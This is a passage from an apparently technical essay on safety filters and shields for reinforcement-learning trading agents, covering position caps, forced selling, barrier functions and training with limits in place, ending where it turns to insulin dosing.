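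A shorter window makes the volatility estimate react faster but also makes it less accurate. If returns are normally distributed, the standard error of the variance estimate is about 30 per cent with 22 days of data and 63 per cent with five. With five days, the agent would pay to trade back and forth on noise. A designer can keep the longer window and have the filter apply the lower of two caps, one based on volatility and one on drawdown, so that a sudden loss reduces exposure even while the volatility estimate is out of date.

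### When many holders sell at once

These calculations assume the agent's orders do not affect the market price. That is reasonable for one small account, but a forced reduction can cause large sales when many traders hold the same position and follow similar rules.

How much an agent has to sell depends on the multiplier. With wealth of 100, a floor of 70 and a multiplier of 4, the position is 120. If the price falls 5 per cent, the position shrinks to 114 and wealth to 94. The permitted position is now 4 × 24 = 96, so the agent has to sell 18, about a sixth of what it holds. With a multiplier of 1, the same price fall reduces both the position and the surplus from 30 to 28.5, so the agent doesn't have to sell anything. Volatility scaling can require much larger sales. If measured volatility doubles, the agent has to sell three quarters of its position, whether or not it has lost money.

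Pedersen (2009), in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit*, shows how forced selling affects prices using an example of two traders who each hold eight shares, priced at $116 a share. Every share sold lowers the price by $1. If one trader has to sell everything and the other does nothing, the price drops to $108 and the seller receives an average of $112 a share.

If the second trader knows about the forced sale, they can profit by selling at the same time. The price then drops to $100, and both traders receive an average of $108 a share. The second trader buys back the eight shares at an average of $104, gaining $4 a share, as the price recovers to $108. The forced seller loses an extra $4 a share and owns no shares when the price recovers.

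*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) gives the full model behind this example. Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that traders who use stop-loss orders or portfolio insurance can become targets, because others can know they will sell after a price fall. Selling ahead of them is profitable when the market is illiquid and the targets' position is large compared with what other traders can afford to buy. If the other traders have enough spare money, their competition to buy keeps the price from overshooting.

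The stock market crash of October 1987 seems to have included selling of this kind. The official Brady Report, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote, describes mechanical selling by institutions using portfolio insurance. Other traders sold because they expected more of this selling, which lowered prices and triggered further sales by those institutions.

Lenders can also force traders to cut their positions. Brunnermeier and Pedersen, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, model traders who borrow against their positions and must put up some of their own money, called margin. Lenders who can't tell whether a price fall reflects bad news or a shortage of buyers may respond to the volatility by demanding more margin. Traders then have to sell, which makes prices more volatile and can raise margins again. In October 1987 the margin on a stock index futures contract rose from $5,000 to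 $15,000. A trader with $150,000 could hold 30 contracts before the increase but only 10 after it, even without any losses.

A more recent case occurred in August 2007, when many computer-run funds held similar portfolios of US shares. They bought shares that their models rated as cheap or rising and bet against the rest. Some had to reduce their positions. Pedersen considers the exact origin uncertain, but thinks one likely contributor was investors in hedge funds who hit their own loss triggers and withdrew money.

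In Pedersen's reconstruction, a typical portfolio of this kind lost about 25 per cent between Monday 6 August and Thursday 9 August, although a standard risk model put its four-day standard deviation at 0.74 per cent. It then regained much of the loss on the Friday and the following Monday. The quick reversal without comparable news about the companies is good evidence that forced selling drove the prices. An agent that cut its position on the Thursday would have taken most of the loss and missed the recovery.

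The designer of a forced reduction has to include the effect of other holders selling in J, the largest plausible price fall. Prices from a period when few traders held the position will understate J. A multiplier of 4 was safe for falls of up to 25 per cent, but a portfolio that loses that much in four days, on borrowed money and with few buyers, may be impossible to reduce on schedule. A lower multiplier leaves less to sell during the fall. Keeping the trigger levels private makes it harder for others to sell first, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen make a similar case against very strict disclosure of large positions. Neither measure prevents other holders from selling, which is one reason exchanges also have market-wide halts.

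## Enforcing a limit when the state is only partly observed

The filter needs a rule for handling actions that break the limit. Suppose the cap is 0.08 and the agent proposes a stake of 0.16. The filter can replace the stake with a different one, move it to the nearest permitted stake, or remove all stakes above 0.08 from the available options before the agent chooses.

### Replacing, moving or removing a forbidden action

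Replacement substitutes a permitted action for the proposed one, which may be a fixed fallback such as not betting or a random choice among the permitted stakes. Projection picks the permitted action closest to the proposal, here 0.08. Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, so if the menu is 0, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, the filter deletes the last two. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) calls a mask a pre-shield and a replacement rule a post-shield.

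When an agent can stake any amount, the forbidden stakes can't be removed one by one from a list. For this case, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) proposes shrinking the whole range of actions. The formula requires the permitted range to have the same centre as the full one, as it would if the agent could bet up to 0.20 on either winning or losing. Shrinking the limits from 0.20 to 0.08 multiplies every stake by 0.4, so a proposed stake of 0.16 becomes 0.064, and one of 0.08, which was already permitted, becomes 0.032.

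With a win probability of 0.58, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Stake placed | Expected log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with no bet | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement with a random permitted stake | 0.04 on average | 0.0053 |
| Projection | 0.08 | 0.0096 |
| Masking a menu | 0.08 | 0.0096 |
| Masking by shrinking the range | 0.064 | 0.0082 |

Projection does well here because growth rises all the way up to 0.16, so the closest permitted stake is also the best one. The closest permitted order may not be the best when an order has several parts. Suppose an agent tries to buy $100,000 of a share and sell $100,000 of an index future as a hedge, and the filter caps the share at $50,000. The closest permitted order buys $50,000 of the share and still sells $100,000 of the future, which leaves the agent $50,000 net short instead of hedged. Rejecting the whole order would be safer.

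Krasowski and colleagues ran the first benchmark of all three methods, using simulations of a pendulum and a two-dimensional drone. They trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods prevented every safety violation, while the unfiltered agents still committed some after learning had settled. On the drone task, replacement with random safe actions earned the most reward on average and intervened much less often than the other two. Projection tended to leave the drone at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remained for the next step, and small numerical errors sometimes made the calculation unsolvable.

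These results are now mostly of historical interest, and they are a poor guide to choosing a trading filter because the agents could observe the full state and the safe region was complicated to compute. In trading, projecting a stake onto a cap only means taking the smaller of two numbers. The choice of method also affects what an agent learns if the filter is active during training.

### What the filter can read and what it has to estimate

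The filter can enforce a cap of 0.08 equally well in both regimes, because it needs only the agent's wealth and the proposed stake. It can also check limits on cash, positions and orders sent against account records, without knowing the market's hidden state.

Even these records can lag behind events. Suppose the agent may hold at most $20,000 of one company's shares. It holds $12,000, and an earlier order to buy $6,000 more is still open. If the agent asks to buy another $5,000, a filter that counts only completed purchases would allow it, and the position could reach $23,000. A safer filter assumes that the open order will go through and cuts the new one to $2,000.

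A limit that depends on the regime is much harder to enforce. Suppose the permitted stake is 0.20 in the good regime and zero in the bad one. The filter has to infer the regime from the same wins and losses that the agent sees. If it uses the same belief as the ideal agent, and treats the regime as bad once the belief in the good one drops below one half, it never changes a bet, because the agent's own stake reaches zero at the same point. In a bad episode, that takes 30 bets on average. A separate estimate could catch an agent with a faulty belief, but it would add no new information about the regime, since it relies on the same wins and losses.

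Krasowski and colleagues state the general condition that a filter can judge safety only if it observes the state correctly within known bounds on the noise. A position meets this condition if the filter counts open orders, but the regime in the betting game doesn't, because every sequence of wins and losses is possible in both regimes.

Liquidity and distance to danger are also estimates. The filter can hold a position to $20,000 even when its forced-sale price is unknown. A limit on exposure therefore limits losses only under an assumption about prices. This is easy to miss in the betting game, where a losing bet always costs exactly the stake.

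One way to enforce a limit that depends on a hidden state is to list every state the system could be in and permit only actions that are safe in all of them, as the filter did with the open order.

### Shields built on the states that remain possible

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built filters of this kind, which they call shields. Their shield tracks the set of hidden states that are still possible, without assigning probabilities to them. After each action, it lists every state the action could have led to from any state in the set, then keeps only those that could have produced the new observation.

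One of their tasks is a maze with traps. Each move carries the agent one or two cells, and the agent can't see exactly where it is. A simplified version is a corridor of numbered cells, where the agent starts in cell 1 and there is a trap in cell 6.

1. After one move to the right, the agent is in cell 2 or 3.
2. After a second move to the right, it is in cell 3, 4 or 5.
3. A third move to the right could reach the trap from cell 4 or 5, so the shield blocks it. Moving left is still allowed.

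If a sensor reading after the second move could have come only from cell 3, the set shrinks to that cell. The shield then permits another move to the right, because the agent can get no further than cell 5. Better information therefore allows more actions under the same limit.

A move can also be harmless in itself but lead to a position with no safe way out. To prevent this, the shield uses winning sets. A set of possible states is winning if some policy, starting from it, is certain to avoid the bad states and reaches the goal with probability one. The shield permits an action only if every set that could result from it, whatever the agent observes next, is also winning. Carr and colleagues rely on a proof that if one belief is winning, so is every other belief that gives nonzero probability to the same states. The shield can therefore ignore the exact probabilities.

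The guarantee that the agent avoids bad states covers training as well as later use. It requires a model that includes every transition that can happen, although the model may also include some that can't. The guarantee of reaching the goal requires the exact list of possible transitions and an agent that keeps trying all the permitted actions, and it sets no limit on how long the agent may take. This second guarantee matters because an agent can stay safe without achieving its goal, as the betting agent did when the drawdown rule locked it at its floor and it could never bet again.

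Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six small grid tasks. With one standard learning algorithm, unshielded agents entered a forbidden state in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes. Shielded agents never did. Giving agents the set of possible states without the shield helped them learn, but they still made unsafe choices.

The shield made less difference to performance in a task where the agent had to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot. Agents that moved at random reached the door about 1 per cent of the time without a shield and 8 per cent with one. The shield often left all the agent's moves open, and the moves it blocked had only a very low probability of causing a collision. Trained agents therefore earned only slightly more reward with it than without. At one point it blocked two directions, and the agent scanned the grid instead, which narrowed down where the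 robot could be.

### Building a shield from parts

Tracking sets soon takes a lot of computation, since 20 hidden states can form more than a million sets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the computation by dividing the problem into parts, such as the four quadrants of a maze, or a vehicle's fuel level and its position. Each part has its own shield and includes the states just beyond its border, so that the shield can block an unsafe exit. The agent may take only actions that all the shields permit. The combined shields keep the agent out of bad states as long as the parts together cover every state and every possible starting point.

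For a 10-by-10 maze, this cut the computing time from 598 seconds to 55. For a 20-by-20 maze, the single shield wasn't finished after 100,000 seconds, but the shields for the parts took 1,605. The paper claims that the method handles problems two orders of magnitude larger than before, but its table of computing times supports a smaller gain. The largest problem solved with a single shield had 10,368 states, and the largest of known size solved in parts had 49,235. Another problem had too many states to count.

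Agents with the combined shields also had no violations. They succeeded in 75 per cent of runs during training, compared with 90 per cent for agents with a single shield, and both groups reached 95 per cent afterwards. The violation counts for unshielded agents are identical to those from 2022, although the later experiments used only four of the six tasks. These counts were probably carried over, so they aren't independent confirmation.

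A trading filter can use the same structure by requiring each order to stay within position, group and leverage caps. But the combined limits may leave no permitted action. If a forced reduction requires the agent to sell $40,000 of shares today and a limit on trading speed allows only $10,000, the agent can't obey both. The designer has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

### When danger is never ruled out

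A shield that ignores probabilities works well if observations can eliminate the dangerous states. In the betting game, observations never eliminate the bad regime, even after 20 straight wins have raised the odds on the good regime to about 30,000 to 1. A shield that forbids betting whenever the regime could be bad would therefore keep the stake at zero forever.

Markets have the same problem, since a share can always lose most of its value overnight. The drawdown cap that assumed prices could fall to zero is in effect a shield of this kind, and it limited exposure to 30 per cent of wealth even when wealth was at its peak. The designer could treat very unlikely events as impossible, but the guarantee would then not cover them.

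Another option is to permit actions whose risk is low enough. The tool that Pranger and Könighofer describe calculates the probability that an action eventually leads to an unsafe state, assuming the safest choices afterwards. It blocks actions whose probability exceeds a threshold, but if they all do, it permits only the least risky one. It requires a probabilistic model and code that translates each observation into a state of that model, so a hidden regime would still need separate treatment.

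A threshold on each action's risk doesn't limit the total risk. If the agent repeatedly takes actions that each have a 5 per cent chance of immediate disaster, a disaster is more likely than not within 14 actions.

A risk budget addresses this by carrying the remaining allowance forward. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a shield that limits the total expected cost of an agent's future actions. A learned estimate gives the lowest future cost that could follow each action. The policy allocates its budget among the actions it might take, and if the average allocation would exceed the budget, the shield makes the agent choose the safest action more often.

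Suppose crossing a wealth floor costs 1 and the remaining budget is 0.04, which means a 4 per cent chance of crossing it. The policy prefers an action with an expected cost of 0.10, and the safest action has an expected cost of 0.01. If the shield selects the safest action with probability λ, and later costs count in full, the budget requires

0.10(1 − λ) + 0.01λ ≤ 0.04

so λ has to be at least 2/3. The agent can therefore take the risky action one time in three, where an ordinary shield would have blocked it every time. But when the agent does take it, the chance of crossing the floor is 10 per cent. The 4 per cent limit holds only as an average over the random choice.

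The guarantee also depends on how accurate the cost estimates are. If Δ is the largest error in these estimates, and γ is the factor by which each later cost counts for less, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to

2Δ / (1 − γ)

With an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2. That may be tolerable in the experiments, where the cost limit was 5 or 10, but it is useless for the wealth floor, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing an excess below one percentage point would require estimates accurate to within 0.00005.

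Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. In the two speed tasks, the cost stayed below the limit throughout training, and in two others it stayed below the limit after a few steps. In the remaining two, where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, the average cost stayed below the limit, but some runs appear to have exceeded it. The theory assumes that the agent observes the full state. If the regime is hidden, an overconfident belief could make the estimated costs too low, and the shield would then permit too much risk.

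A risk budget therefore suits harms that an owner can average over many occasions, such as small breaches that each incur a fee. It is much less suitable for a lender's threshold, where one breach closes the account.

### Control barrier functions

A filter can also limit how quickly the agent approaches danger. A control barrier function assigns each state a number h, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At each check, the filter permits only actions that satisfy

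h(next) ≥ (1 − α) h(now)

where α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α makes the filter more cautious.

In the betting game, h can be the surplus of wealth over a floor. Suppose wealth is 90, the floor is 70 and α is 0.4. The surplus is 20, so after the next bet it must be at least 0.6 × 20 = 12. A losing bet costs the whole stake, so the agent can stake at most 8, or about 0.089 of its wealth. If it proposes 0.16, the filter reduces the stake to 0.089.

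In a market, let A be the money invested and J the largest price fall expected before the next check. The condition becomes

h − J × A ≥ (1 − α) h

which simplifies to A ≤ (α/J) × h. This is the portfolio-insurance formula with a multiplier of α/J. In the betting game J is 1, so α is simply the share of the surplus that the agent may stake. For a single floor, the barrier function therefore adds nothing new. Its advantage is that a filter can combine several such conditions and find the closest trade that satisfies them all.

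*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) uses a filter of this type for an agent that hedges with products linked to the S&P 500 share index and the VIX, an index of expected volatility. At each step, an optimisation finds the trade closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies the barrier condition and limits on trade size, trading speed and direction. The filter records which limit was binding, so a risk manager can see why it changed a trade.

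The mathematical guarantee holds only if the model's errors stay within known bounds and the optimisation finds a solution without slack, which is the amount by which a trade may break a condition when no trade satisfies every condition. Zhang reports no violations of the hard limits whenever a solution without slack existed, but this is close to true by definition. How often the filter needs slack in a stressed market would be a better measure of its value. The tests also used only synthetic markets.

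In *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Barrier Functions for Adaptive Risk Management*, Li, Huang and Tam (2023) apply a barrier function to a share portfolio. They treat the true state of the market as hidden and measure the portfolio's risk from how the shares moved together over a recent period. The controller adjusts the portfolio when this risk is too high. The controller also relaxes its constraints in rising markets and tightens them in falling ones.

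This limit depends on an estimate, so it has the same delay as volatility scaling. If a crash follows a long calm rise, the measured risk will be low and the constraints loose when the crash begins. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't always hold risk below a chosen level. A barrier on wealth is more dependable because the filter can read wealth and its past peak from the account, but it still relies on a guess about J.

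### When the price jumps between two checks

The filter can't act between checks, so a sudden fall hits whatever position it last permitted. Here is what happens with wealth of 90 and a floor of 70 if the agent holds the largest permitted position:

| Assumed worst fall | α | Largest position | Wealth after a 25% fall | Wealth after a 40% fall | Wealth after a 70% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
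| 25% | 1 | 80 | 70 | 58 | 34 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 32 | 82 | 77.2 | 67.6 |
| 100% | 1 | 20 | 85 | 82 | 76 |

With α = 1, any fall larger than the assumed one breaks the floor. A smaller α leaves a margin, because a single fall breaks the floor only if it exceeds J/α, which is 62.5 per cent in the second row.

More frequent checks let the filter reduce the position as prices fall gradually. If a share closes at $100 and opens the next morning at $60, extra checks don't help because, as when a stop overshoots, no price in between was available to trade at.

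After a jump, the filter may also have no permitted action left. If wealth has fallen to 58, h is −12, and with α = 0.4 the condition requires h to rise to at least −7.2 by the next check. Even the safest action, holding only cash, fails because it leaves h at −12. The filter needs a separate rule for this case, such as closing all positions and waiting for human approval, though it can't close them if the exchange has suspended trading.

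Krasowski and colleagues note that hard guarantees are generally impossible when disturbances have no upper bound. This applies to a short position, because the price can rise by any amount before the next check. A guarantee is possible for a position whose worst loss is known in advance, such as shares bought without borrowing or a purchased option. If the filter counts these at their full value, as in the last row of the table, wealth stays above the floor however the price moves, but the largest permitted position falls from 80 to 20.

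## Training the agent with the limit in place

A policy trained without the filter will keep proposing stakes of 0.16, and the filter will keep cutting them to 0.10. In the betting game this does no extra harm, because 0.10 is the best stake available under that cap. With a stop, however, one loss can end all later betting, so an agent trained with the stop in place may learn to stake less before it triggers.

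### Four ways to combine a limit with training

| Method | What the policy can learn | What restrains the live agent |
|---|---|---|
| Add the filter only at deployment | Nothing about the limit | The filter |
| Train and deploy with the filter | What happens after the filter changes its proposals | The filter |
| Subtract a penalty from the reward for each breach | That a breach has a price, which a large enough gain can cover | The policy alone |
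| Add a term for breaches to the training loss | To choose permitted actions in situations like those in training | The policy alone |

The training loss is the quantity the learning algorithm reduces when it adjusts the network. A term in the loss acts directly on the policy's choice in each situation, while a reward penalty acts only through estimates of total future reward. Designers can also combine these methods, such as a filter and a penalty.

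Training with the limit in place can teach an agent to avoid triggering it. Suppose the betting game is shortened to two bets per episode, and the filter blocks all betting once drawdown reaches 10 per cent. An agent trained without the filter stakes 0.16 on the first bet and, if it loses, can't place the second. An agent trained with the filter stakes just under 0.10, so it can still place the second bet after losing the first.

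| Agent | First stake | Expected log gain over both bets |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 0.16 | 0.0258 |
| Stop present in training and deployment | Just under 0.10 | 0.0240 |
| Stop added only at deployment | 0.16 | 0.0215 |

Training with the stop recovers more than half of what the stop would otherwise cost, but not all of it.

### The best return within the rules

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. In its setting, the agent must never enter a given set of failure states. The safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in that set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged, which makes it the least restrictive filter that prevents all failures.

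With a perfect filter, the agent never leaves the safe set, even during training. A learning algorithm that converges when applied to ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. When run through the same filter, the best policy it can find earns as much as the best policy that never breaks the rules.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. When the agent proposes action a in state s, the filter carries out φ(s, a). The highest achievable value V then satisfies

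V(s) = max over a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and γ the factor, below 1, by which later rewards count for less. As a runs through all possible proposals, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions. The maximum is therefore the same as if the agent could choose only among safe actions, and that is the equation for the best rule-obeying policy. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal.

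An agent that trains with the filter can in principle do equally well whether the filter projects a forbidden stake onto the permitted range, replaces it with no bet, or shrinks the whole range of stakes, because in each case every permitted action results from some proposal. If the filter multiplies every stake by 0.4, the agent can learn to propose 0.20 to stake 0.08.

The theorem uses the best rule-obeying policy as its benchmark, which earns 0.0240 in the two-bet game. The theorem doesn't guarantee the 0.0258 that the best unrestricted policy earns, so it is consistent with the earlier argument that a binding limit makes an ideal agent worse off.

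Whether a filter is perfect also depends on the rule it enforces. If the owner's rule is that wealth must stay above a floor, a fixed cap of 0.10 is not a perfect filter. It blocks larger stakes that would be safe when wealth is high, and permits stakes that are unsafe when wealth is close to the floor. An agent that trains with this cap can at most learn the best policy the cap allows.

The theorem assumes that the filter has access to the state, so it does not cover limits that depend on a hidden regime. If only the agent needs the regime, the proof can use an exact belief about the regime instead, but a trained network only approximates that belief.

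### What the experiments found

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of tasks for safe learning. In one task, the car drove to a goal while avoiding four pillars and a wall. In the other, it followed a circle as fast as possible inside a wall.

The experiments used two approximations of a perfect filter. The rollout filter simulated the proposed action followed by a cautious backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a safe stop. The value filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was safe. Each method ran with five random seeds.

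Agents with the rollout filter had no violations in either task. Those with the value filter had some, but fewer than agents without a filter. Agents with either filter had final returns at least as high as those of unfiltered agents. On the circle task, the rollout filter produced the highest return and the fastest learning, probably because it stopped the car from wasting training time on crashes into the wall.

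The unfiltered agents also had incentives to follow the rules, since one type had a budget for violations and the other type's episode ended at the first violation. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much an agent could earn by ignoring the rules. The car could make itself safe by stopping, but a trader holding a position that nobody will buy is still exposed after it stops trading.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence on whether the filter should be present in training. The team trained a policy through a learned filter on a similar circle task, then repeated the experiment without letting the policy learn from the filter's effects. Average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100 to 98.4 per cent. Each figure comes from only three seeds. The team also points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee the safety of their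 own controller, because its learned filter is imperfect.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in a simulated game where two four-legged robots race to reach each other's touchdown line. Robots that trained with the filter won 76.5 per cent of their games. Robots that trained by four other methods and received the same filter only at deployment won between 41 and 54 per cent. Adding the filter late made these robots safer but barely changed how often they won, because they kept proposing moves that it had to correct.

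The gain from training with the limit in place can be much smaller. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained simulated drones to follow a figure of eight, with a maximum possible return of 250, and used a filter on all of them in the final test. Drones that trained without a filter or a penalty scored 200.2, and those that trained with the filter and a penalty for its corrections scored up to 214.1. Drones that trained without the filter but with a well-chosen penalty for violations scored 210.3, so the penalty alone produced most of the improvement.

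### A stop can be one more hidden variable

The theorem also requires the filter's response to depend only on the current state and the proposed action. A drawdown stop depends on the highest wealth so far and, after it fires, often on the time left in a waiting period. If the agent doesn't observe these, the filter can respond differently in situations that look identical to the agent.

Suppose half of the two-bet episodes start at peak wealth and half start with a 5 per cent drawdown carried over from earlier trading, with the stop still at 10 per cent. At the peak, the best first stake is just under 0.10. With the existing drawdown, the agent would have to stake less than about 0.053 to avoid a stop if it loses. A stake that small gives up so much growth that the agent does better to stake 0.16 and risk a stop.

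An agent that can't see its drawdown must use the same stake in both cases. Its best stake is just under 0.10, which gives an average log gain of 0.0218. An agent that sees its drawdown averages 0.0228. The difference is small in this game, but it comes entirely from showing the agent a number that the filter already has.

The designer should therefore include in the agent's observations:

- the current drawdown
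- whether the stop is active
- the time left in any waiting period
- the number of automatic restarts already used.

With these included, the stop depends only on the state again. Even a network with memory may need them, because its memory may not reach back to the last peak.

Seeing the stop doesn't always make an agent more cautious. In the example, the agent stakes more at a 5 per cent drawdown than at the peak, and a loss takes drawdown to about 20 per cent, twice the limit. It has little to lose from being stopped because only one bet remains after this one. A longer episode would give it more reason to protect its future bets. The designer can also prevent this behaviour by adding a forced reduction.

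### Which action to store

Learning algorithms improve a policy from records of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the agent proposes 0.16 and the filter reduces it to 0.10, the designer has to choose which number to store as the action.

Whether to store the proposed action or the executed one for training depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's own actions, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues store the proposed action. The update uses the probability that the policy assigned to the action it proposed, and that action was 0.16. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions that came from elsewhere, so the designer can store either action. If the executed action is stored, the agent can learn from the filter's actions as it would from expert demonstrations.

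The training record can contain either the stake the agent proposed or the stake that was executed, and both choices have a weakness. Suppose an agent with a belief of 0.9 proposes a stake of 0.50 and the filter reduces it to 0.10. If the record contains the proposed stake, the agent learns that staking 0.50 earns 0.0110 of log growth on average. That is true with the filter in place, but without it the agent would lose 0.0560 on average. If the record contains the executed stake, the agent learns the correct effect of staking 0.10, but it gets no experience of larger stakes and may badly overestimate what they would earn.

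The designer can keep both numbers in the log and give the learning algorithm the one it needs. The agent also has to observe the position it holds after the filter acts, or it will plan its next trade from a position it doesn't have.

### Dependence on the filter

An agent that trains with a filter may have no reason to learn to avoid the actions the filter blocks. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) compared several kinds of filter and concluded that training with one always risks making the agent dependent on it. It also found that on-policy algorithms benefited more from training with a filter than off-policy ones.

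In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), agents trained with a safety filter and one common algorithm collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes once the researchers removed the filter. The paper attributes this to action aliasing, in which different proposed actions lead to the same executed action. Under a cap of 0.10, for example, proposed stakes of 0.10 and 0.50 have the same result, so the agent can't learn which is better. Agents trained with another algorithm collided in only 8 per cent of episodes. Training the policies to imitate filtered actions eliminated collisions in the original three-agent setting, but with 16 agents, collisions still occurred in 2 to 13 per cent of episodes.

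Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduced dependence by subtracting a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. These are the drones' average returns for different penalty weights:

| Penalty weight | With the filter | After removing the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

In theory, any positive penalty weight should be enough, because with the filter in place, proposing 0.16 has no advantage over proposing 0.10. Without the filter, the penalty would have to outweigh the extra growth from the larger stake. In the drone experiment, though, small weights were too weak to change what the agents learned. With larger weights, the drones kept their return after the filter was removed but still broke some constraints.

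An agent trained with a filter does not always come to depend on it. Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) note in *Internalizing Investment Mandates* that when Carr and colleagues switched off their shields after training, the agents continued to behave safely. But an owner can't assume their own agent will do the same, so blocking all orders if the filter fails is safer than letting the agent trade without it.

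Loosening a limit can also expose gaps in what the agent learned. Suppose the belief in the good regime is 0.75, so the win probability is 0.55 and the best stake is 0.10. Under a cap of 0.10, an agent that proposes 0.50 does no harm, because the cap reduces its stake to 0.10. If the owner raises the cap to 0.20, the same proposal becomes a stake of 0.20, and expected log growth falls from 0.0050 to about zero. The agent should therefore train with the new cap before trading under it.

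### A position limit where the best policy is known

*Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization* (Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues, 2020) tested a position limit in a simulated market simple enough that the best policy could be worked out. The agent saw its own position and a signal that predicted part of the next return. It paid a cost proportional to the size of each trade and could hold at most two units, long or short. The best policy is to buy up to the long limit when the signal is high enough, sell down to the short limit when it is low enough, and otherwise keep the current position.

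The researchers first enforced the limit by clipping any position that exceeded it. Clipping gave the algorithm poor information about how to adjust the network, and training diverged for half of the 16 agents. They then added a smooth penalty for proposals that would exceed the limit. The penalty was almost zero at a position of 2, rose to 10 at 2.5 and levelled off near 20. Clipping with this penalty was the most reliable combination they tried. A constant penalty and an exponentially rising one both failed.

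With noise-free rewards, the agents then earned an average of 0.856 per step, about 95 per cent of the 0.901 that the reference policy earned. With noisy rewards, which are more realistic, some agents still diverged. The published results give no median for these runs, which suggests that at least half of them failed.

Clipping is a perfect filter for a position limit, so in theory the agents could have learned the best permitted policy without the penalty. The failures show that an algorithm may not find this policy even when it exists and the agent observes everything relevant. The soft penalty helped the agents learn, while the clip still enforced the limit.

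### Investment rules that change with the regime

Yıldız and colleagues tried to build the rules into the policy itself. Their agents divided money among ten funds that held shares, bonds or commodities. A statistical model used market data to label each day as bull, bear or crisis, and the label determined which rules applied. Shares had to make up 40 to 80 per cent of the portfolio in a bull market, 15 to 50 per cent in a bear market and at most 30 per cent in a crisis, so no fixed portfolio could satisfy all three rules.

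The training loss included a term based on the estimated probability that the policy's action would satisfy the rules. At each step, the method sampled eight actions from the policy and scored each with a smooth version of the rules, so that the algorithm could tell which adjustments would improve compliance. The agents trained on data from 2005 to 2020. The test ran from January 2021 to May 2026, with no filter and five random seeds for each method:

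| Training method | Days in breach | Total return | Worst drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, no regime label | 96.2% | 115.7% | 32.2% |
| No rules, with regime label | 97.9% | 92.2% | 29.4% |
| Penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 58.7% | 22.9% |
| Term in the training loss | 4.8% | 39.8% | 25.4% |

The unrestricted agent saw the regime label but still raised its share holdings from 55 per cent in bull markets to 68 per cent in crises. The agent with the rules in its training loss held 49 per cent in shares in bull markets, 38 per cent in bear markets and 23 per cent in crises. The reward was the daily return and had no term for risk, so the unrestricted agent had no explicit incentive to hold fewer shares in a crisis.

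The remaining breaches were more common just after the regime changed. In a version of the agent with a slightly weaker loss term, the breach rate in the first three days of a bull market was 22.3 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent later. In crises the rates were 25.6 and 12.4 per cent. The agent was slow to buy shares when a crisis ended and to sell them when one began. The test included only about 18 early crisis days, so the crisis figures are rough.

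Yıldız and colleagues attribute about a third of the crisis breaches to delay in the regime model. This explanation seems incomplete, because the same regime label determined the rules and appeared in the agent's observations, so a late label would delay the rules and the agent's information equally. The agent also saw labels and prices from the previous five days, and may have been responding to those. If the label was late, the agent could hold too many shares in a real crisis without the study counting a breach.

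An agent can also have a low breach rate while ignoring the regime. When the researchers widened the rules until the three permitted ranges largely overlapped, breaches fell to zero, but the agent's share holdings differed by only about one percentage point between regimes because it had found one portfolio that satisfied every rule. A designer who wants the agent to respond to the regime should check for this overlap before training.

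A simple external rule did better than any of the agents trained to stay within the limits. It started with equal amounts in all ten funds and moved the portfolio into the permitted range for the current label. It had no breaches, returned 58.1 per cent and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the agent with the loss term. The test covered only one period and ignored trading costs, but in it the learned policy had no advantage to offset its breaches. Yıldız and colleagues still consider a live filter essential. They expect it to make fewer corrections to a policy trained their way, but they did not test the two together.

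## Applying the three limits to insulin dosing

A trading filter can cut a position by ordering a sale, but an insulin pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered under the skin. That insulin keeps lowering glucose for hours, so a limit based only on the next dose may act too late.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. Many wear a sensor that estimates their glucose every few minutes and a pump that delivers a slow background dose, called basal insulin. Larger doses, called boluses, cover meals and correct high readings. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). High glucose mostly causes damage over years, while low glucose can quickly cause seizures, coma or death.

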